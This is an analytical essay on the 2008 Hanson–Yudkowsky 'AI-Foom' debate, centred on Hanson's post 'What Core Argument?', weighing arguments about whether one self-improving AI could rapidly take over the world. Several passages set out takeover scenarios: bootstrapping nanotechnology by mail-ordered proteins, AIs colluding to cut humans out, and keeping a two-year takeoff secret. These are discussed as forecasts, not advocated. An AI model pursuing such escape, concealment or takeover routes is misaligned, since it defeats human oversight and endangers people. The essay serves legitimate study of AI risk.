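# Hanson's "What Core Argument?" (2008) and the case for a sudden, local AI takeoff

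## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about by December 2008

On 10 December 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a short post, "What Core Argument?", on the blog Overcoming Bias. It concerned a prediction by his fellow blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the AI safety group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought there was a serious possibility that one AI would improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind and could take over the world. Readers had been asking Hanson to return to the core of the case for this, and he answered that the case had little at its core.

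Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about the subject that summer, and Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dates the whole debate from June to December 2008. The main run of posts began on 12 November. Yudkowsky's institute later collected them, with the authors' comments and guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "What Core Argument?" is 53rd of the 55 posts before the postscript in the order listed by LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, so it relies heavily on vocabulary and arguments from earlier posts.

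"Foom" was the debaters' word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities caused by the AI improving itself. The self-improvement is recursive if a better design also makes the AI better at finding the next improvement. A seed AI is a weak AI built to start this process. In a local takeoff, one project outgrows everyone else combined, while in a global takeoff, many AIs and firms grow fast together. Hanson expected a different kind of machine intelligence, the whole-brain emulation or "em", to come first. An em is a particular human brain copied into software.

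### Common ground and the size of the gap

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their heated exchange suggests. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written for the 2013 book, begins with a list of shared views. According to the list, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that people might build it by emulating brains or by writing the code directly. They also thought that long-term trends were a weak guide to the future, that mathematics and deep insight could beat crude trend-fitting, and that somebody should be working on how to make such machines "friendly". Sotala took the list from Hanson's *Setting The Stage* (2008), where Hanson says only that the two "seem to agree". Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky did not dispute the list, but he objected to being credited with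 the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he said belonged to I. J. Good.

Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. His guess about Yudkowsky was probably low, since a reader's comment under *Setting The Stage* cites Yudkowsky as giving more than 70% to an "AI foom" event, though it is unclear whether both men meant the same event. Even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe is high, which may be why Hanson considered the scenario unlikely but still wanted some people working on friendly AI.

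### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson pointed out that tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a circle where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve unusually quickly for a while. These bursts usually run out, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy much.

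Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has identified a promising set of tools and wants venture capital to push them through a burst of rapid improvement. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will suddenly expand and, in effect, take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. If the tools are replaced with an AI's own code, the business plan describes a local foom.

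The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. Hanson suggested that if a small group with a head start could ever pull far ahead of the rest of the world, this looked like the group. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and his skilled team then did so for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

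Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas had held Engelbart back, and thought that traveling through time to see modern software would not have helped him much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore asked in *Friendly Teams* why anyone should find the story of a small team of AIs taking over the world reasonable if the UberTool story is not.

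Engelbart's team is only one case, and other factors complicate it. Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world, and a group that loses its funding may fail regardless of how many insights it needs. The team's ordinary pace at toolmaking is harder to explain away, because a self-improving loop should have sped up toolmaking first.

Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". His reason drew on a June post in which he distinguished the thing that does the improving from the thing it improves. Scientific discoveries make further discoveries possible, but the human brain that makes them stays as it was. Likewise, better tools did not rebuild the brains of Engelbart's engineers. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, and Yudkowsky thought this would break with everything since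 life began.

The two came closest to a shared framework on 16 November, when Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. For example, the lead tends to be larger when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a new resource or a change in its own structure. He thought recursivity, together with the way early wins feed later ones, let human brains take over the world when Engelbart could not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from early wins than human teams with tools would.

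### Which past events count

If Engelbart was the wrong comparison, Yudkowsky owed a better one. He offered two, the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

Yudkowsky wrote in *The First World Takeover* that the universe had no cumulative search before the first replicator. A star that burned for longer passed nothing on to the next star, but a molecule that copied itself passed on its pattern, and errors in some of the copies produced nearby designs, some of which copied themselves better. For illustration, he supposed that such a molecule had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident. If it then made ten billion copies, the chance of coming across the pattern rose to 10⁻²⁰. He thought the errors mattered far more than the number of copies, since they began the search that led to everything now alive. The first replicator had no others to exchange improvements with, and every living thing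 descends from it. He saw human minds as the second break, because a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design.

Hanson accepted this history but disputed its use as the standard of comparison. He instead used the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, because each had suddenly raised the rate of growth. He drew on economists' studies of growth, whose concepts many researchers had tested. He also noted that farming and industry had produced a much smaller gap between winners and losers than the origin of life had, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

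Hanson had also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the history of growth. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson could not find this pattern. Humans, farming and industry brought jumps of similar size, and he thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers.

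Yudkowsky replied that it had never occurred to him to derive predictions like these, and that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new breed of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy a day may replace the old breed while the number of wolves falls, even though the design has improved. The point is fair, but if a speed-up in the search for better designs can't be seen in population and output, the historical record is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's theory as well as against it. Hanson's argument was also uncertain, since his series has only three members and he himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

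Since Yudkowsky was still laying the groundwork, Hanson wrote out the argument for him in *AI Go Foom*. In this version, a machine can rewrite all of its code, which a brain in practice cannot, so it improves faster than a brain, and faster still as it gets smarter. Whatever its initial handicap, the system with the higher growth rate wins in the end. Hanson asked whether this was close enough to be worth answering, and Yudkowsky offered a different version. He proposed fitting curves to the history of life and thought, then applying them to an AI that puts much of its effort into improving its own ability to improve. He argued that the result is either flat or a foom, depending on whether the AI is past a threshold.

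He illustrated the feedback with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. But economies already grow exponentially, so exponential growth alone does not amount to a foom. Whether one happens depends on how strong the feedback is. By 21 November Hanson was telling Yudkowsky that they could not debate much further until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly.

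### Architecture, content and the twenty insights

Hanson's *Wrapping Up* (2008), posted on 7 December, is the clearest statement of where he thought he and Yudkowsky differed. The "real sticking point" was locality, or how one project could get so far ahead of all the others. Hanson did not object to the idea of fast growth itself. He wrote that past trends were reason to watch for a transition within the next century, lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times higher.

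Hanson answered by distinguishing a system's content from its architecture. Content is the system's many small, modular features, such as separate pieces of knowledge and skill. Architecture is the part of the design that matters most and is hardest to swap in and out. In a large community of AI developers with real customers, similar architectures and a common stock of content, AIs might improve mostly by accumulating content, at a rate that depends mostly on how much they already have. The whole industry could then grow very fast, but a firm that starts from the same shared stock as its rivals would have no obvious way to get far ahead of them. A local foom needs large, discrete improvements that one project can find by itself, which in Hanson's terms means insights into architecture.

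How many would it take? Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough extra power to find the next:

2 × 2 × … × 2 (twenty times) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty such insights would make the system about a million times as effective, which Hanson called "nowhere near enough" to take over the world. Even that calculation favors a foom, because it assumes that every insight multiplies the effect of all the earlier ones and that the next one never becomes too hard to find. Hanson also understood Yudkowsky to mean a rise from unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, and twenty insights in three weeks is roughly one a day.

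Hanson had looked for a dense sequence of powerful architectural insights in AI research and had not seen one. He saw endless variation on a few recycled architectures, in systems that had too little content. He asked what evidence there was for such a sequence, and whether natural selection had ever produced one. He still held this view in a later passage that Muehlhauser quotes, writing that architecture had mattered only modestly to performance in 60 years of AI research.

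Yudkowsky raised a different objection in a comment on the post. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than to argue that AIs as a group will not outrun humans. If AIs did outrun humans and had no built-in regard for them, he argued, they could easily agree among themselves to cut humans out. Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. He argued that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. This disagreement would remain even if Hanson were entirely right about locality, because Yudkowsky also feared a global takeoff.

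### Two attempts to find the root

The next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky tried to identify what lay behind the dispute. He complained that Hanson's models treated minds as closed boxes, much like human minds but cheaper to make and more numerous. The models left out larger brains, redesigned software and even faster thinking, which were the changes that interested Yudkowsky most. He argued that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot match one person, and that ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century. An economist who treats better minds as simply more minds will therefore get the wrong answer. Yudkowsky compared a simple growth equation of his own with one of Hanson's papers, and suspected that Hanson's rule against untested concepts was not his real reason for rejecting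 the equation.

Yudkowsky's criticism was partly wrong. Hanson pointed out that he had written about communities of faster ems, and that any model good enough for forecasting has to leave out detail. On 9 December he added that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, that their models contain too little humanity. He said a model could treat bigger hardware and better software as parts of minds that AIs buy and sell. How easily anyone could improve those parts, and how much the improvements would add to a mind's abilities, was "exactly the debate we've been having". An economic model can therefore include changes inside a mind, but someone still has to specify how steeply the returns to those changes rise, and neither man had measured that.

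Hanson tried to describe the disagreement himself the same day in *Two Visions of Heritage*, which contrasts what each man thought the future inherits from the past. Hanson thought that competition slowly builds up useful content in cells, minds and economies, and that architecture changes only occasionally. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that a small team of geniuses builds a seed AI that reinvents everything from scratch, takes over the world with little warning, and from then on rules as a god that loves whatever its makers told it to love.

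Yudkowsky protested that this did not represent his views "even poorly", but did not say what was wrong with it. Instead, he questioned Hanson's half of the comparison, asking what good Hanson expected from a future in which values kept changing until almost nobody shared his own. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be, and promised to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out.

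## Hanson's post of 10 December 2008 and the comments beneath it

Hanson wrote "What Core Argument?" as a reply to his readers, though the title sounds like a challenge to Yudkowsky. He made a demand of Yudkowsky only in the comments. The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky prints five comments beneath the post, three by Yudkowsky and two by Hanson, and in the last one Hanson tells Yudkowsky to make "a direct and clear argument".

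Yudkowsky had in fact named a core two days earlier, when he complained about the closed boxes in Hanson's models. He wrote that it concerned what happens when someone opens them and starts changing the brain designs inside. Hanson quoted the sentence on 9 December in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008), where he took it as one more complaint about economists. He left it out of the next day's post, which reviewed the evidence that an AI could grow so far so fast.

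### Twenty orders of magnitude in a week

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be suggesting that a seed AI might go in roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, "or sixty doublings". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two figures don't quite match:

log₂(10²⁰) = 20 × 3.32 ≈ 66

Sixty doublings are only about eighteen orders of magnitude. Sixty-six doublings in a week would mean one about every two and a half hours. Hanson's own forecast was already extreme by ordinary standards, since he guessed that an economy of machine workers would double every week to every month. On his reading of foom, the AI doubles 66 times in the week his fastest economy takes to double once.

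Yudkowsky questioned the figure, and Hanson explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". The world has roughly ten orders of magnitude of humans, so he reasoned that anything able to take over the world must be about that much bigger than one human. The other ten orders must come from the AI's starting point, which would presumably be far below a human.

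Hanson gave no reason for starting the AI ten orders of magnitude below a human, at one ten-billionth of a person's capacity. An AI that started level with one person would need about 33 doublings, or one every five hours. He also assumed that a conqueror must match everyone else's combined output. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of addition when he argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

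Yudkowsky's account had three stages. People would spend "some number of years" pushing the AI up to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it had nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and by some further orders of magnitude after that. Twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded right to him only for the tail end. He did not say in the comment how long the middle stage would take, but on 1 December he had defined a fast takeoff as one lasting weeks or hours, so Hanson's one-week timescale had a basis in Yudkowsky's writing.

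The top of Yudkowsky's range is a factor of a million, which Hanson had already called nowhere near enough in his example of the twenty insights. Much of their disagreement therefore depended on nanotechnology, which they had argued about on 2 December in the comments on Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?*. Yudkowsky thought an AI could order custom proteins by mail and build from there, because ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson found it extraordinary that a "week-old box" which had done nothing visible except order a few proteins could know enough to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Neither man returned to this dispute on 10 December, though Yudkowsky's arithmetic relied on nanotechnology.

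Yudkowsky also thought that a week sounds short only to humans. A 2 GHz processor core can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, posted on 9 December, he argued that the range between those numbers is narrow on a logarithmic scale, so an AI that fooms at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. He rightly called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. The conclusion depends mostly on the choice of scale, and some steps would not go faster on a faster processor. His own example of ordering proteins allowed 72 hours for each delivery.

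### Specialists and precedents

Hanson next appealed to outside opinion, writing that such growth was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists or most other specialists would estimate, though he cited no survey. Yudkowsky did not respond to this beneath the post, but two days earlier he had argued that growth economists had only ever studied humans, so he would expect their methods to work for describing humans, "full stop". Hanson thought that the people who had spent decades testing growth models were best placed to judge.

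Hanson and Yudkowsky also looked for a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialized in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson. Jones had seen and liked Hanson's growth paper, but he and Hanson had not discussed Yudkowsky's concepts. Hanson offered to forward an email from Jones about one of Yudkowsky's posts, and the printed exchange ends there without a verdict.

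Hanson also wrote that the usual historical comparisons suggest nothing like this rate of growth, and asked why anyone should accept Yudkowsky's alternatives, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Yudkowsky didn't answer this question in the comments. Even if we accept his comparisons, they don't imply a takeoff within a week. Both events show that a newcomer can far surpass all its rivals, which supports a local takeoff. But natural selection took millions of years to get from an ape's brain to a human one. A week-long takeoff would need some other cause, and Yudkowsky's main candidate was feedback.

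### The growth equation

Yudkowsky had set out a simple model of feedback on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). It starts from Moore's law, which he took as the rule that computing speed doubles every eighteen months. If t is calendar time in suitable units, chip speed s is

s = eᵗ

Now suppose that the chip engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Faster chips let them do more thinking in each calendar month. Progress then depends on y, the amount of time the engineers have experienced, so that s = eʸ. But chip speed is also the rate at which they experience time, which gives

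dy/dt = eʸ

To solve this, collect the y terms on one side and integrate:

e⁻ʸ dy = dt

−e⁻ʸ = t − C

y = −ln(C − t)

C is a constant fixed by the starting conditions. As t approaches C, both y and chip speed, which equals 1/(C − t), grow without limit. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, so the whole endless series takes only 36 months. If the engineers benefit from each small gain at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling, chip speed becomes infinite after about 26 months.

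Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and pointed out that physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. In the model, if an obstacle would have stalled chip progress for ten years among ordinary humans, the engineers still experience all ten years, although this would take only two weeks on the calendar if their chips were 256 times faster by then. He added that faster minds were less interesting than better ones, which the model leaves out.

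Another limitation, more important to the dispute with Hanson, is that Yudkowsky put the entire economy on the new chips, including customers and investors, so everyone speeds up together. The result is a global takeoff in which no single project would gain a lead, even if the equation were exactly right.

Hanson repeated his objection from *Wrapping Up* that dozens of relevant factors usually grow together. Many speed each other up, yet total growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can derive infinite growth. A real foom would need a feedback loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

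The following illustration, which does not come from the debate, adds one such effect to Yudkowsky's equation. Suppose that a share f of the engineers' work is something that faster thinking cannot hurry, such as making and testing a physical chip. A piece of research that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f)/s for the thinking and f for the rest. Since s = eʸ, the equation becomes

dy/dt = 1 / [(1 − f)e⁻ʸ + f]

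When f is zero, this is Yudkowsky's original equation. When f is above zero, the first term in the brackets approaches zero as chips improve, and dy/dt levels off at 1/f. Chip speed then grows exponentially, doubling every 18f months. If a tenth of the work is fixed, the doubling time falls from 18 months to 1.8 months and stays there.

Here any fixed share produces steady exponential growth, without fine-tuning. That is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that the result is either flat or a foom, which he defended by saying that anything in between needs "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". But exponential growth can still be extremely fast. For chips to double every two and a half hours, as in Hanson's reading of foom, the fixed share would have to be about one part in 5,000. Yudkowsky in effect set it at zero by giving his engineers robotic hands and sensors that sped up along with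 their chips. Hanson was right that the equation proves little by itself, though he didn't estimate how strong the muting effects are.

### Chimpanzees and chip designers

Hanson discussed diminishing returns again in the next part of the post. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "some story" about chimpanzee and human brains, meant to show that mind design doesn't get harder as the easy improvements run out, but that he himself had "yet to comprehend this argument".

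Yudkowsky had made the argument on 1 December in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Natural selection works without insight, through small changes to what already exists, and he treated its power as roughly constant while brains evolved. If better brains had become much harder to find, each advance should have taken much longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain did not need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet humans can make things far beyond a chimpanzee's ability. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brains had met no diminishing returns up to at least the human level.

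The argument is easier to follow than Hanson suggested, but it depends on selection pressure having been equally strong throughout. Yudkowsky suggested that selection on the brains of human ancestors might have intensified over the last few million years, in which case progress could have stayed steady even as improvements became harder to find. What humans can make also depends on knowledge handed down over generations, a point that critics later developed into a rival explanation. Yudkowsky also allowed for a "loophole" in which returns diminish for designers with insight even though they had not for blind evolution.

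Computer chips were a case that somebody could check. Engineers use existing computers to design better ones. If they need ever faster computers just to keep up the same rate of doubling, chip design has diminishing returns. But the steady rate is no sign of diminishing returns if the engineers' computers hardly matter. Yudkowsky thought they hardly mattered. He guessed that engineers at Intel would need about nineteen months for a doubling with only computers from 1998, and about seventeen with computers from 2018. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

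Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, commented on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the rate of progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, and engineers find them by simulating the chip's physics, so better simulations let them design with less margin for error. When Yudkowsky asked him to estimate the overall effect, Harris guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he assumed no gain in the manufacturing process, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip, because much of the work on it consists of physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had had "no idea" that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

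Hanson was therefore right to cite Harris against Yudkowsky. Harris also reported that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the extra computing power had gone into handling the added complexity. The chip industry is a real example of a strong feedback loop, and its growth was exponential, as Hanson would have expected. But Intel's engineers still thought at human speed, so their record can't show what would happen if the designers sped up too.

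In the comments on 10 December, Yudkowsky narrowed his position, claiming only that mind design doesn't run into diminishing returns up to human intelligence, not that it never does. He argued that progress should continue just above that level because human intelligence is not a privileged point on the scale and has many visible flaws.

Hanson did not see why visible flaws in human thinking implied that returns would not diminish. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could get past the human level just by correcting those flaws. He said scientists spend little of their effort on the key insights and a great deal on chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas and going to the bathroom. He thought removing this waste would speed up the cognitive part of science by at least three orders of magnitude. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make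 a car.

Hanson makes the stronger case in this exchange. Some of the waste is easy to remove, but a machine that works 168 hours a week instead of an office worker's 40 gains only a factor of four. Red herrings are harder to avoid, because researchers often identify them by following them, and a mind that could tell in advance would already have much of the insight it was looking for. Yudkowsky also limited his claim to "the cognitive part". If a tenth of research is physical work at a fixed speed, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole process only about ten times faster.

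### What a badly designed brain can show

Hanson ended the post with a long quotation from *True Sources of Disagreement*. In the first part, Yudkowsky describes exhausting himself by asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. Hanson introduced the next part, with the words "His answer", and there Yudkowsky calls the human brain a haphazard thing that evolution threw together. He says that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he sees no reason to suppose that evolution came nearer to the best possible design in the brain's software than in its hardware. He adds that most possible minds lie far outside the small human region. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

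Yudkowsky first commented that the extract was never an answer to that question. The question was "simply what I actually happened to be doing that day". The original post supports him, since the extract is part of his guess about why he and Hanson disagreed. But the correction doesn't help his case much, because it leaves the question about insights unanswered.

In his next and strongest point, Hanson accepted that evolution's poor workmanship suggests there are substantial architectural improvements to find. But he wrote that this "says nothing" about how much architecture contributes to a mind compared with content, or how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly.

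Yudkowsky's figures on neurons and transistors partly get around this. A mind would need no architectural insight to gain a millionfold increase in speed from faster hardware. But somebody would still have to get such a mind running, and rival projects can buy fast hardware too.

The chimpanzee example supports Yudkowsky's case better on architecture and content than it did on diminishing returns. In an earlier exchange about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, he had argued that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but could never explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Content is of little use to a mind without the machinery to understand it. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that no chimpanzee can learn. The example shows that a mind needs a suitable architecture,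 but not that a mind which already has one would gain more from further architectural changes than from more content.

Yudkowsky's comments beneath the post didn't address how quickly anyone could find the improvements, but other readers did. One thought the failure to build AI so far was evidence that human intelligence might not have a large advantage over evolution in designing minds. Another answered that people had been working on the problem for about a century, while evolution had had multicellular life for about a billion years. At a million times evolution's speed, that work would still take a thousand years. An AI working on its own design might search much faster than people do, but Hanson was asking how much faster.

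## Yudkowsky's list of positions and the dispute over asking for one argument

Yudkowsky responded to "What Core Argument?" the next day, 11 December 2008, with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of fourteen positions that he deliberately gave without justification. The list is formally a reply to *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson's sketch of their two outlooks, which Yudkowsky had rejected without saying what was wrong with it. He wrote that giving a bare list went against his inclinations, but that they could discuss his reasons only "after we get straight what my positions are".

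Most of the items concern an AI's values. Yudkowsky expected a foom to produce an AI with the wrong values by default, and he thought programmers should not write their own moral or political opinions into an AI. Five deal with foom and how intelligence works.

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could do more than a human while using less data and fewer computing operations. A few programmers acting as teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough. This matters for locality because such a project would hardly need the knowledge other firms had built up. At some point the AI would become able to keep improving itself, and its abilities would then rise steeply to near the limits of its hardware. He placed this threshold no higher than the level of an AI that could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well below it.

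He also wrote that intelligence means being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things, and that it is "mostly about architecture", which is mostly about deep insights. His example was the Bayes net, a mathematical diagram of which variables influence which, because a mind that looks for causes in this way can learn about almost anything. Hanson had written four days earlier that the dispute probably came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find insights into it. Yudkowsky now took a position on the power of architecture, but said he had not yet written much about it on the blog. The example doesn't support his case for a local takeoff either, since researchers published the work on Bayes nets openly and anyone could use it.

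### A foom of two years

Yudkowsky wrote in the item on speed that "the core argument does not require one-week speed", and that a foom lasting two years would still carry its weight. He did not say what the core argument was. Hanson had objected to growth of twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings, in a week. The same growth over two years is much slower:

730 days ÷ 66 doublings ≈ 11 days per doubling

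Hanson guessed that an economy of ems would double every week to every month, so eleven days falls within his range. But his guess was about the output of a whole economy, while Yudkowsky was describing one AI's abilities. The eleven-day figure also depends on Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude. If the two years covered only the two to six orders that Yudkowsky expected before nanotechnology, the AI would double every 37 to 110 days, more slowly than Hanson's economy. Either way, the two men seem to disagree more about locality than about speed.

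Speed does affect locality, though. Suppose two projects grow at the same steady rate and one starts a day later. If they grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, the leader is always about 700 times ahead. If the same growth takes two years, the later project is only about 6% behind, and the leader would need a head start of about fifteen weeks to be 700 times ahead. Head starts of that length are common enough, but they give a rival much longer to copy, steal or buy what the leader has. Yudkowsky's allowance of two years therefore makes the growth easier to believe, but it also makes it harder to explain how one project could get so far ahead.

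Hanson commented that if a two-year foom was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

Hanson's figures from the day before give a rough idea of what the project would have to hide. His AI started ten orders of magnitude below one human and finished ten above. At a steady rate, it would match one person after a year and 100,000 people after eighteen months. There might be little to see at the halfway mark, which helps Yudkowsky's case, but the last six months would be much harder to conceal. Readers discussed whether secrecy was realistic. One cited Apple and hedge funds, which keep secrets fairly well, and another asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public. A third said that a longer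 foom is less likely to stay local, however good the security is, because another AI might be taking off somewhere else.

Yudkowsky had given a separate argument for locality on 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages. AIs with different architectures would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned, or to sell each other improvements to their code. Nobody in 2008 could buy a standard package of processed knowledge and plug it into a new AI program, so he expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them.

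Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then converge on standards. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers rather than build working systems. Yudkowsky was describing the AI field as it was, while Hanson was predicting that it would develop like other industries. Neither could show that his pattern would hold once AIs began improving themselves.

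### Yudkowsky's reasons for offering several arguments

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, posted on 9 December, Yudkowsky explained why he did not rest his case on one argument. He tried to ask whether anything ruled out a given future, rather than what would happen. Anyone who allows several possibilities has to discuss them all, which makes the theory look complicated and its author unsure. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who said that lawyers rarely end a murder trial by offering the jury three alternative motives, such as hiding an embezzlement, jealousy and revenge for a blocked promotion. Yet it is more likely that at least one of three things is true than that all of them are.

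A demand for one argument can therefore favor a case that sounds simpler because it omits relevant reasons. Yudkowsky had made this point on 4 December in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He wrote that he could have based his whole case on the leap from chimpanzees to humans, and that it would have sounded like a simpler story based on verified history. But he would have had to leave out his other reasons.

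He did think a good argument should survive compression. After working through the details, he checked whether he could still fit the idea on a T-shirt, and he gave three examples:

- If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research?
- Humans resemble chimpanzees in brain design but are far more powerful, so the upward slope must be very steep.
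- Humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky said that a slogan would not convince him if it were the whole argument, but that it helped show that the conclusion did not depend on every detail being right. He called the three slogans "to some extent disjunctive", because a foom could happen even if only one of them were true.

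Hanson had accepted a similar principle on 6 December, when he replied to Yudkowsky's suggestion that the objection people give is often not their real reason for disagreeing. Hanson answered that there "need not be just one 'true objection'", since many factors can together lead to an estimate. By the same reasoning, the view being objected to can also rest on many factors.

### The antiprediction about timescales

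Yudkowsky also used the idea of an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of outcomes. He described a man who put his chance of winning the Australian lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. "You won't win" needs no evidence beyond the fact that a ticket is one combination out of millions, even though it sounds like a prediction that needs more.

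Yudkowsky used the same kind of argument to defend his claim that a foom will probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He thought the range between, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ sequential operations, was a narrow target. A faster AI would overtake any AI that needed more than a century, which leaves less than a week.

The target is narrower or wider depending on the range of durations that seem possible and the scale used to measure them. Yudkowsky mentioned the scale from the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, to the age of the universe. The table spreads the probability evenly over that range, and then over a smaller one.

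| Possible durations | Scale | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of universe | Logarithmic | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | Logarithmic | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | Ordinary | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |

The first row supports Yudkowsky, but more than half of its range covers durations too short for a 2 GHz processor to complete one cycle. In the second row, the range Yudkowsky had called a narrow target is the most likely result. In the third, a foom in under a week is almost impossible. The two-year foom that Yudkowsky allowed for on 11 December takes about 10¹⁷ operations, which is in the middle of his "narrow target" range.

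In a 2012 discussion, *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman*, one reader objected that only "less than a week or more than a century" counts as an antiprediction, and that "less than a week" needs further evidence. Yudkowsky's remark about faster AIs isn't such evidence, because it assumes that some AI will be fast. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader called Venu noted that Yudkowsky expected most AIs not to foom, even if they could modify themselves, and asked why he didn't antipredict that none would. Yudkowsky called this a reasonable question and referred Venu to his earlier posts on recursion and hard takeoff. He therefore still needed those arguments to show that a foom would happen at all.

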